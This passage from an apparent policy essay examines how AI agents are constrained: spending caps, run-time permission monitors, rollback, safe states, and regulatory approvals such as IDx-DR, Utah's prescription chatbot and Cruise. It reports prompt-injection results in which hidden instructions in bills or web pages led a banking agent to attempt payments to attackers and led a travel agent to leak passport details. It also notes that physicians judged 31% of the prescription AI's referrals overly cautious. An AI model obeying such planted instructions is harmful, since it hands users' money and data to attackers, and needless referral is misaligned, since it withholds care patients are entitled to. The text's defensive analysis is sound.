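| Rate | Aircraft per pilot | 400 refunds an hour | Starting another copy takes seconds |
| Reversibility | None, since nobody can undo a crash | A 24-hour hold before the money leaves | Some actions can be undone and others can't |

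Combinations of tools are the hardest part for a reviewer to assess. An agent that can read order histories and send email can send one customer's address to another, which neither tool can do alone. The number of pairs to check rises from 10 with five tools to 1,225 with 50.

Buffer zones also can't protect against AI agents as they do against drones. A runaway drone threatens only the area around its route, but an agent with open internet access can reach a server on another continent in under a second. The limit on what the agent can connect to therefore has to work every time.

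### How far a $200 cap goes

The clean test of 10,000 decisions couldn't rule out 300 serious errors per million. Suppose that the shop makes a million refund decisions a year and that its payment software refuses to send more than $200 for any order. Those errors can then cost at most:

300 × $200 = $60,000 a year

The earlier figure of $120,000 was based on an assumed average loss of $400 per error. With the cap, a mistake about a $3,000 laptop costs no more than one about a $200 coat, so the shop no longer has to guess which orders the agent will get wrong.

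The cap creates work for employees. If 8% of requests are for more than $200, they have to decide roughly 220 cases a day, which takes 18 hours at five minutes each. The cap also limits only the losses from wrong payments. It doesn't protect a customer whose valid claim the agent refuses or whose address it reveals.

The $60,000 figure also depends on the number of errors, which an attacker can increase. If 5,000 people copy a message that tricks the agent into paying, the shop loses $1 million, even though every payment is within the cap. The shop therefore also needs a daily cap on total refunds. If it normally refunds $100,000 a day and the agent must stop at $150,000, the attack costs about $50,000 on an ordinary day. In the worst case, every fraudulent request arrives before the genuine ones, and the attack costs $150,000.

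The agent then has to stay stopped until someone finds the cause, or it will lose the same amount the next day. Genuine customers wait for their refunds while it is stopped, and a busy week after the holidays could trigger the cap without any fraud. Narrower caps reduce both problems. If gift-card refunds usually come to $500 a day, a separate daily limit of $2,000 on them would stop losses from a flaw in the gift-card policy after at most ten payments of $200, while other refunds continue.

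All copies of the agent must share one total spending limit. If a hundred copies each had their own $150,000 limit, together they could pay out $15 million. OpenAI combines individual and overall limits for businesses, although these cover use of its models, not purchases. According to OpenAI's *Manage usage limits and overages in ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu*, each user's limit and the cap for the whole workspace apply independently, so raising one person's limit doesn't raise the workspace cap.

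### Checking each action before it happens

A model may not follow limits that the shop writes into its instructions. *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) tested three models that had an explicit list of permitted tools and a direct ban on all others, and found that they didn't reliably keep to the list. When separate software hid the forbidden tools and checked every call, unauthorized use fell to zero. This should hold for other models too, because the software blocks a forbidden call before it reaches the tool. The result doesn't show that the list permitted the right tools, and it doesn't cover an agent that passes work to another agent with broader permissions.

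Such software is a run-time monitor for the language model. *Progent* (2025) describes a system in which each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its inputs. The system blocks any call that no rule allows. For the refund agent, a rule might allow a payment only if it is for $200 or less, is for an order placed by the customer who is writing, and goes back to the card used for that order. A short program can check each condition, and the fallback can be as simple as passing the case to an employee.

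*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) used a language model to translate written company policies into rules of this kind. The rules then ran without a model and used only facts from the tools and the user's messages, not the agent's claims. In simulated airline customer service, the rules cut the share of the agent's changes that broke the policy from 66.3% to 2.6%. In a retail version, the share fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. Nearly all the remaining violations came from gaps in the translation.

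Some of the translated rules would have made the agent useless. For example, the clause "authenticate the user before any action" was translated into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools that authenticate users. Automatic consistency checks repaired or removed 37% of the proposed airline rules and 13% of the retail ones. Only ten airline rules remained, so a person could read them all.

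Blocking forbidden actions can also help an agent succeed. When an airline agent makes a forbidden change, for example, it often leaves the booking in the wrong state. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, four handwritten checks raised an airline agent's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%.

Yu and colleagues also tested their rules against malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads, such as a bill or a web page.

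| The agent's work | Successful attacks without rules | With rules | Legitimate tasks completed without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% | 0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Office email and files | 7.3% | 0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| Team messaging | 70.5% | 0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |

The banking agent still tried to pay the attacker in 42.4% of cases, and the rules blocked every attempt. By the 3/n rule, zero successes in 288 attacks is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 1%. The design of the payment rules is stronger evidence than the count, because they allow payments only to accounts that the user named or that appear in past transactions. Rewording the attack doesn't make an unknown account acceptable. In eight of the 288 cases, however, the agent sent the payment to a different account from the transaction history, which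 the policy permitted.

How much legitimate work the rule blocks depends on where the agent gets its targets. A banking customer usually names the person to pay. In team messaging, an agent may have to summarize an article a colleague posted and send the summary to the team. The rule can't distinguish the colleague's link from an attacker's, so it blocks both. A company that loses most of the agent's usefulness this way will be tempted to loosen the rule, and the 0% figure won't apply to the looser version.

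Other systems have produced similar reductions. When Yu and colleagues tested Progent against the same banking attacks, 5.6% succeeded. They could test only the version in which a language model writes the rules, and they note that Progent's developers reported 0% with handwritten rules. In *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025), enforcing a policy outside the model cut the success rate from 99.5% to 0% for attacks that give an agent more privileges than it should have.

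These checks differ from monitoring, in which people or other models examine an agent's behavior for signs of trouble. Outside reviewers have found gaps in agent monitoring, so an approval shouldn't depend on monitoring alone.

### Undoing what an agent has done

A permission check happens before an action, while rollback is an attempt to reverse the action afterward. Databases can cancel a set of changes if one of them fails. This doesn't work once an agent has changed something in an outside system, because the shop can't delete a payment from a customer's bank. Engineers therefore use a method called a saga, which *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes. They break a long job into small steps and give each step a compensating action. For a refund, that might be a new charge to the customer's card.

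*SagaLLM* (2025) applies this to language models. It records the inputs and results of every step, works out which later steps depended on the failed one, and reverses them in order. *RAC* objects that SagaLLM relies on a model to find the right compensating action. If the agent misread the refund policy, the same model may misread it again while planning the repair. Choosing compensating actions in advance avoids this, but only for steps that someone foresaw.

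*POLAR* (2026) describes another system, STRATUS, that saves a computer system's state before each group of changes. If the changes make things worse by a measure of severity, an "undo agent" reverses them. This suits repairs to computers, where the earlier state is known and nobody outside has acted on the changes yet.

Many actions are only partly reversible. *POLAR* treats reversibility as a matter of degree, and *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) sorts actions into three classes of reversibility when the policy is written. The shop can fully restore an order's status in its own database. It can try to recover a refund, but the card may have expired or the customer may dispute the charge. It can't undo the disclosure of one customer's address to another. The architecture requires explicit permission for actions in this last class.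 The paper also notes that recovery becomes harder when several agents work at once. If a second agent has already resold the returned coat, canceling the refund doesn't restore the earlier situation.

Delaying an irreversible action can leave time to cancel it. Suppose the shop holds each refund for 24 hours and checks it against the parcels that arrived, and this catches 70% of wrong payments. The maximum loss then falls from $60,000 to $18,000. The shop has to look for the errors itself, because few customers report being overpaid.

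There is little evidence of how well rollback works in practice. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that run continuously, found that researchers study rollback as a mechanism but almost never measure whether it succeeds. It proposes deliberately causing partial failures and recording how often the agent recovers, how much it loses and what resources the recovery takes. *UndoBench* (2026) has since introduced a test that scores recovery separately from skill at the task. Until such results exist for a particular agent, a safety assessment shouldn't give its rollback much credit.

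### Three tasks and their safe states

A drone that loses its command link still has to land, whereas an AI agent that loses its connection to the model usually stops and leaves its task unattended. Whether stopping is safe depends on the task.

| Task | Is stopping safe? | Can actions be undone? | Who inherits half-finished work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying invoices | Usually, for several days | Sometimes, if the bank acts before the money moves on | Accounts staff, who must know what has been paid |
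| Renewing prescriptions | Only until patients run out of medicine | Only until the patient takes the medicine | Doctors or pharmacists, if enough are available |
| Operating a power grid | Only if other controls take over at once | Switching can be, but not a blackout or damaged equipment | Control-room staff, within minutes |

For an agent that pays invoices, the safe state is simply to stop paying, because most suppliers can wait a few days. Its designers can therefore make the monitor sensitive and accept many false alarms. Stopping halfway through a payment is a harder problem. If the agent sends the money but stops before recording it, whoever takes over sees an unpaid invoice and may pay it again. Payment software can prevent this by attaching the invoice number to every payment and refusing a second payment with the same number.

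The banking rule can also block payment of a legitimate invoice. In one of Yu and colleagues' tasks, the account number appeared only on the bill, so the rule refused the payment as it would have refused an attacker's. A company can instead keep a list of suppliers' accounts that an employee has verified by phone. Payments to a new supplier then wait until an employee verifies the account, which is acceptable because the agent can stop safely.

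An AI system already renews prescriptions in a Utah program. This work leaves less time to respond to a failure, since suddenly stopping some epilepsy drugs, for example, can cause seizures. Suppose an agent handles 2,000 renewals a day, patients ask a week before their medicine runs out, and the clinic's staff can handle 500 a day if the agent stops. A request that arrives one day after the failure waits three days. One that arrives two and a half days after the failure waits seven and a half days, so the patient runs out of medicine. Staff can take urgent cases first, but the fallback still fails within days unless the clinic has more people ready or restores the agent. A second agent helps only if it doesn't depend on the same model provider.

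Mistakes are also hard to detect early. If the agent renews a drug that has become unsafe for a patient, the harm may appear weeks later, after the agent has made the same mistake with other patients. Canceling the prescriptions helps patients who haven't yet collected them, but doctors have to find and examine those who have.

On a power grid, supply and demand must match continuously. If the agent stops and leaves every setting unchanged, the grid may stay safe for some minutes, until demand shifts or a power station fails. Older automatic controls therefore have to keep running underneath the agent and take over without its help. Grid operators already plan for the loss of any one line or generator, and a run-time monitor could also block any action that would let such a loss overload the remaining ones. An agent that reroutes power in six steps would then have to choose an order that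 leaves the grid safe after each step, because control-room staff may have to take over after the third.

Those staff also need to know when the agent has failed. In August 2003, an alarm system at an Ohio utility stopped working without its operators noticing, which contributed to a blackout that affected about 50 million people. False alarms about an agent on a grid are harmful too, because each unnecessary handover gives staff only minutes to understand a network in a state they didn't choose.

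### Harm within the limits

Permission checks can't stop an agent from giving bad advice. In Yu and colleagues' travel tests, four of the five successful attacks only made the agent recommend a particular hotel. The agent didn't need a tool to do that, so there was no tool call for the rules to block. In another travel case, an agent emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had given it. The policy allowed the email because it only banned sending such details to addresses the user hadn't named.

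*Reason Less, Verify More* concludes that fixed checks help only with policies that software can evaluate from the state of the system. A program can tell whether a refund is above $200, but not whether a customer understood a warranty after the agent explained it. If the agent wrongly says the warranty has expired, the customer may give up a valid $900 claim. The records would show a polite conversation and no payment, so a shop that measures only its payouts would count the error as a saving.

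A rule for prescriptions can likewise check the drug, the dose and the date of the last blood test, but it won't detect that the patient mentioned dizziness in passing, or that the agent should have asked about it.

Reviewers with the relevant expertise have to look for these harms by reading a random sample of cases. Suppose the shop's agent gives seriously bad advice in one conversation out of 500. In a year with a million conversations, reviewers who read 10,000 would find about 20 examples, enough for a rough estimate of the rate. By then, about 2,000 customers would have received bad advice. Sampling can support a decision to restrict or withdraw the agent, but it comes too late to serve as a fallback for customers the agent has already misled.

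### What OpenAI's dots may do

OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, show how a developer sets limits on an agent with a very broad job. The company launched them in September 2026 and opened them to ChatGPT Plus subscribers on December 2. OpenAI says a dot can schedule meetings, arrange travel and debug computer systems (CBS News, *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*). *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) quotes the company as saying that dots can connect to "over 4,000 apps". When the user isn't working with a dot, it looks through connected apps for ways to help, using read-only tools.

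For connected apps, OpenAI lists up to four levels of permission. ChatGPT can ask every time, read without asking, take low-risk actions without asking, or, for eligible apps, take any action. The low-risk level applies unless another setting overrides it, and sensitive actions may need approval or be refused. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that users can also watch, stop or redirect a dot's tasks. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (OpenAI, 2026) also describes user-written rules and a separate check before a dot acts. The check's value as a safeguard depends partly on whether it can fail for the same reasons as the dot.

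Purchases have a stricter limit. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) says that every purchase requires a security check and that the agent never gets the user's card details. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, explains that the user reviews the items and the total, then approves them with a method such as a fingerprint scan. The payment network then issues a substitute card number. This is firmer than OpenAI's approach in 2025, when the company trained an earlier agent to refuse banking transactions and aimed to have it ask before buying anything. But a fingerprint proves only who approved the purchase, and someone who approves ten a day may stop reading the details.

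Letting an agent sign in to websites is a much looser kind of approval. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) reports that once a user approves a login, the dot stays signed in until the session expires. Until then, it may be able to do much of what the user can do on the site, so a short list of permitted tools no longer describes its limits well. OpenAI says its protections against hidden instructions on web pages reduce the risk but don't remove it.

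Other companies also limit what agents can do. Constantin reports that Amazon stops agents from buying on its platform, United Airlines plans to block them from booking tickets, and the brokerage Schwab and the bank JPMorgan block them too. A company that can recognize an agent can block it even if the agent's own safeguards fail.

Dots may also write to refund agents. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a dot that notices that a television the user recently bought now sells for $300 less, checks the store's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request. At the shop with the $200 cap, an employee would have to decide that request. But if thousands of customers' agents found the same gap in the policy on one morning, and each refund fell within the $200 cap, only the cap on total refunds would limit the loss.

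OpenAI expects users to eventually let their agents handle purchases entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. A cap of $500 a month, for example, would then have to replace the separate approval that users now give for each purchase.

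## What regulators have approved AI to do without a human decision

OpenAI didn't need a regulator's approval to release its dots. But in medicine and on public roads, the law reserves many decisions for licensed people, so a company usually needs approval before its software can make them. A few regulators have given that approval, each for a narrow task.

### An eye test without an eye doctor

In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized IDx-DR, software that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic damage that can lead to blindness. It was the first AI system the agency allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the images. A clinic assistant takes the photographs, and the software reports that it has found more than mild disease, that it hasn't, or that the images aren't good enough to analyze.

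The permission is narrow. According to a copy of the FDA's decision summary published by Innolitics, a medical software consultancy, IDx-DR is for adults with diabetes who have never been diagnosed with this eye disease. Clinics may use it with only one model of camera. The FDA also requires a warning that the software doesn't look for glaucoma or any other disease.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the main evidence, a trial with 900 patients at ten primary care sites. The company froze the software before the trial. The people taking the photographs had never photographed an eye and got four hours of training, much as the FAA wants pilots of average skill to fly drone tests. Professional photographers then took wider images of the same eyes, and three expert readers graded them without seeing the software's results.

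Both sets of results were usable for 819 patients. The software found the disease in 173 of the 198 who had it and correctly cleared 556 of the 621 who didn't. Because the trial deliberately recruited patients with poorly controlled diabetes, the rates were adjusted, giving a sensitivity (the share of sick patients it caught) of 87.2% and a specificity (the share of healthy patients it cleared) of 90.7%. The targets, set in advance, were 85% and 82.5%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below the 85% target.

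The software missed about one sick patient in eight. A nearly identical version had caught 97% of sick patients in a laboratory study, so the miss rate was about four times higher in ordinary clinics, where the software was judged against a stricter standard. It caught all 16 patients with the most advanced form of the disease, but a sample that small is consistent with a true miss rate of up to 17% for such cases.

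A regulator can accept these error rates because later examinations and tests can limit the harm from mistakes. A patient with a positive result goes to an eye specialist, so a false alarm leads to an unnecessary examination. If the software can't give a result, the clinic must retest or refer the patient, which matters because 10 of the 33 patients whose images the software rejected had the disease. If the software misses the disease, treatment may be delayed, but the patient should be tested again later. Like Garmin Autoland, the software can be imperfect and still be much better than the likely alternative. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes had been getting eye examinations on schedule, and Abràmoff and colleagues cite studies in which ophthalmologists caught only 33% to 73% of cases by the same standard.

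The FDA and the company also agreed in advance on how to handle updates, under a protocol that specifies how large a change in performance requires a new submission. For version 2.3, which the FDA cleared in June 2022, the company ran the new software on images from the original trial and reported a sensitivity of 87.7%, according to Innolitics' *K213037 · Digital Diagnostics, Inc. · PIB · Jun 17, 2022 · Ophthalmic*. A drone maker can't rerun old test flights with new software in this way. But a developer that keeps reusing the same images may gradually fit its software to them, so the old trial data become less convincing with each update.

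*Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that the FDA cleared a competitor, EyeArt, in 2020, and that IDx-DR's maker claims to have deployed its system in more than 1,000 clinics. The FDA cleared a third product, AEYE-DS, in November 2022 after a study of 531 people in which it reached a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 91%, according to Innolitics' *K221183 · Aeye Health, Inc. · PIB · Nov 10, 2022 · Ophthalmic*. Its maker has continued to test it, and *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports on three trials with more than 1,200 patients. All three products screen for diabetic retinopathy. The tests have improved over eight years of approvals, but software still has no general permission to diagnose patients.

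### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah has allowed a much broader task with much less evidence in advance. In January 2026, Doctronic began using an AI chatbot to renew prescriptions there. Normally only a licensed professional may do this, but a 2024 law allows the state to waive such rules temporarily for AI companies. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can grant a waiver only if the agency that regulates the industry agrees, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

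The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets out the terms. A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The system checks the prescription against a national pharmacy database, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent laboratory tests. If everything fits its guidelines, it can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a physician. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

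The chatbot may not start a treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The original list of drugs it could renew had 192 entries, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), and Doctronic left out all injectable drugs. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that several drugs have since been removed, including one for irregular heartbeats. Blood thinners were still on the list in July. Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the state's medical licensing board, objects to including them because they can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer.

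*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes Utah's use of the same approach for Nolla Health, a company whose system will write first prescriptions for acne creams. Physician review decreases in stages.

| Physician's role | Doctronic renewals | Nolla acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Approves each prescription before it goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
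| Reviews prescriptions afterward | Next 1,000 patients, every decision | Next 500 patients, daily |
| Reviews a sample | 5–10% of renewals, monthly | A sample, weekly |

This is a sensible way to collect evidence, because the first stage uses real patients while a physician can still stop a mistake. But the samples are small. If Doctronic completed both of its first two stages without a serious error, the 3/n rule would give an upper bound of one seriously harmful mistake per 417 patients, or about 240 per 100,000. Physicians wouldn't quickly find a rare problem in the final stage either. If one renewal in 1,000 were seriously wrong, physicians who read 5% of 10,000 renewals would see an average of 0.5 such errors.

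### Results and objections in Utah

In May, the state published results for the first five months. Doctronic's AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The AI referred the other 28% to a physician, who considered 31% of those referrals overly cautious.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* also gives a higher figure of 97%, which counts renewals that at least one physician approved. A second physician reviewed a case only when the first wanted more information, so the second review could only raise the agreement rate. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic and judged each case from what the AI had gathered, so their review was not fully independent of the errors it was meant to catch. If the chatbot never asked about dizziness, for example, the physician would not have that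 information either.

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that nobody had reported a serious safety incident after about three months. Doctronic's own analyses rated the disagreements between its AI and physicians as minor-to-moderate risks at worst. A third-party report on deliberate attacks identified possible weaknesses, though the state said hard limits were in place to prevent unauthorized dispensing of controlled substances. The office said it didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits. After seven months, physicians were still approving every renewal, so the program had produced no results for the AI acting alone.

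Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state in April to suspend the program immediately. They had learned of it only after it was running, and argued that each prescription renewal needs a fresh clinical judgment. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) states that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a physician still checked every renewal. The physician's check is a good reason not to suspend the first stage, but it doesn't support the later stages, in which the AI would renew prescriptions without a physician's review at the time. The American College of Physicians objects to those later stages.

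The state has responded to some of the criticism. It commissioned an independent evaluation, set up a working group with the board and tightened its requirements on health records, since those records could supply facts the chatbot failed to ask about. The agreement requires a review of every decision for 1,000 patients in the second stage, but Fierce Healthcare describes that stage as a check of 10% of cases. If the state accepted the smaller sample, it would lose nine-tenths of the evidence from that stage.

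It is also unclear who would pay for a mistake. The agreement preserves patients' right to sue Doctronic and protects the physician named on an AI renewal from state discipline if they had no direct contact with the patient. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace in *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts haven't settled how far the company behind the AI is responsible. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI. The maker of IDx-DR accepts liability by contract, which is clearer, but *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls this arrangement exceptional.

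Utah can waive only its own laws. Doctronic's executives wouldn't tell reporters whether they had asked the FDA for permission, and the agency said it had not authorized any AI chatbot. The company and the state regard prescribing as the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, considers the law unsettled until Congress passes a bill like the one before it that would let AI systems prescribe with state approval. The FDA required a 900-patient trial for software that refers people to a specialist, but Doctronic's chatbot, which may eventually renew blood thinners by itself, has started without any published trial of its renewals.

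Utah is expanding the program anyway. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) reported three new approvals in October, including Nolla's. Nolla's system can choose only from treatments approved in advance, which is similar to limiting an AI agent to a list of permitted tools. The state has about 40 more proposals to evaluate, according to *Healthcare AI*, its slides for the medical board.

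### Driverless cars and the Cruise suspension

California approves the vehicle and the service separately, much as aviation does. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and public use. Companies also need permission from the state's utilities commission to charge passengers. They must define the roads, speeds and weather in which their cars will drive. For driverless tests, they must maintain a link to people who can monitor the car and talk to passengers, and give police and firefighters instructions for dealing with the car. The car's fallback is a "minimal risk condition", which usually means stopping somewhere reasonably safe.

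On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Staying there would have been safe, but its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and carried out the fallback for a minor crash, which was to pull over. The robotaxi dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 meters).

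The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later. It said the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety, because company staff had shown officials video only up to the first stop. Cruise disputed this. A law firm hired to investigate found that staff had tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection and hadn't pointed out the dragging. Cruise soon stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled 950 cars to change their software. It later paid a $1.5 million federal penalty for incomplete crash reports and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false one. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

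The permit let the DMV take the cars off the road after one crash without first proving that their overall crash rate was too high, a power that many AI regulators lack. But Cruise's other cars kept driving with the same fault for three weeks, partly because the DMV depended on the company for video of the crash. A regulator would depend on an AI company for its logs in the same way unless the permit gave the regulator direct access to them.

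Waymo, the largest US robotaxi operator, reported 127 million miles without a human driver through September 2025, with about 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. This is strong evidence on injuries but weaker evidence on deaths, because even if no one had died, 127 million miles would be too few to rule out a death rate of 2.4 per 100 million miles, about twice the US average.

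Waymo's fallback of stopping the car is usually safe for a single robotaxi, but dozens stopping on the same evening can delay fire engines. During a power failure in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars reached dark traffic lights and asked remote staff to confirm what to do. The requests piled up, and stationary cars blocked traffic.

New UN rules for automated driving, which a working party completed in January 2026, require more evidence before approval. A manufacturer must present a safety case showing that the car drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human. Authorities also examine how the company manages safety, and the car must pass tests on tracks and real roads. If the system can no longer drive, it must bring the car to a stable stop. After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its cars and report serious events. Countries that approve vehicle types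 can apply the rules through an independent authority. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own compliance with federal vehicle standards.

### What the EU requires and the US recommends

Each of these approvals covers one kind of task. The closest thing to a general rule is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires that people be able to oversee "high-risk" systems effectively, including those used in hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. They must understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, and be able to override or stop it. The organization using the system must give them the training and authority to do this.

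The article doesn't require a person to approve each action. Its strictest provision requires two people to confirm certain identifications made from biometric data, such as faces. For most other uses, one supervisor could watch many agents, as long as the oversight is effective for the risk involved. But the law sets no numerical threshold for effectiveness, so a company could give its supervisor a stop button and a training course without measuring how many serious errors that person catches in time.

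The duty was to apply from August 2, 2026. EU negotiators agreed in May to postpone it until December 2, 2027, for listed uses such as hiring, and until August 2, 2028, for AI in products that have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. For most of the listed uses, the provider will assess its own compliance. The shop's refund agent probably falls outside the high-risk rules.

The United States has no federal approval for AI agents in general. In February 2026, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched an initiative on standards for agents, including standards for securing them, identifying them and controlling what they may access. In aviation terms, such standards could become means of compliance. But the center can't require anyone to follow them, and no agency has written the certification basis they would help to satisfy.

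### Licenses, private inspectors and capture

Some experts want to license AI systems the way states license doctors. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, argues in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* that medicine needs common standards for when an AI is ready to practice. One model Utah is considering would combine training evaluated by the FDA, a "digital residency" monitored by the state, and continuing enforcement. Lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license medical AI.

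The residency is the best part of this idea, because it tests the system on real cases under supervision. The license transfers less well from doctors to AI, because a company may replace its model within a month of the examination. Mello warns of "scope creep", in which a company changes an approved tool substantially without comparable scrutiny. An AI license would need a rule for updates like the one for IDx-DR.

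Others would have private organizations do the checking. In 2023, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets", in which governments set the required results and license private regulators to achieve them. A 2025 California bill, SB 813, would have let approved private bodies certify AI models and given certified developers some protection against lawsuits.

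The main arguments for private inspectors are expertise and speed. Government agencies struggle to match AI companies' salaries, and the FAA took years to certify a delivery drone, far longer than an AI model now stays current. Private inspectors could hire specialists and add staff as demand grew, but they might be expensive. A shop whose agent can lose at most $60,000 a year won't pay $100,000 for an inspection, so mandatory certification would favor large companies unless the price depended on how much harm the agent could do.

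Competition can also make inspectors lenient, because the companies they inspect choose and pay them. A German certification body approved the quality system of PIP, a French company that was secretly filling breast implants with industrial silicone. Aviation has had a similar problem because the FAA let Boeing employees do much of its certification work. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents reported signs of undue pressure. A government could reduce this risk by assigning inspectors itself and paying them from a common fund.

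Public agencies can have conflicting duties too. Utah's AI office must both protect the public and foster innovation. The FAA had a similar pair of duties until 1996, when Congress removed most of its mandate to promote aviation after a fatal airliner crash. Pressure can also come from the profession whose work is at stake. A policy director at the Cicero Institute, which drafted a template for the state licensing bills, attributes resistance to medical AI mainly to doctors' economic fears. Doctors do have an interest in keeping the work, but Smith could still be right about stomach ulcers. Published evidence and reviewers with no stake in the outcome would help regulators resist both kinds of pressure.

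### Who would hold the certificate

The holder of an aircraft's type certificate is responsible for the whole design, including parts bought from suppliers. IDx-DR fits this pattern well because one company submitted the software, named the camera and accepted liability. For the refund agent, one company trains the model, another may write the surrounding software, a third runs the payment system, and the shop sets the policy. Each could plausibly blame another for a wrong payment.

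The AI Act partly settles who is responsible when a general-purpose system is adapted for a high-risk use. The company that adapts it takes on the provider's legal duties. The regulator can then hold one company responsible, but that company may not be able to inspect the model's training or stop the developer from withdrawing the version it tested.

Aircraft engine certification is probably a better model for dividing the work. An engine has its own type certificate, which limits how aircraft makers may install and use it, but the aircraft maker must still show that the complete airplane is safe. A model developer could likewise document a fixed version of its model, including its known weaknesses and the uses it supports. The company applying to use an agent would then be responsible for the complete system and the particular job it does.

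This could work for refunds or prescription renewals, where the applicant can list the tools. It doesn't work for OpenAI's dots, because their 4,000-plus apps form about eight million possible pairs, and no certificate holder could test every combination it would be responsible for.
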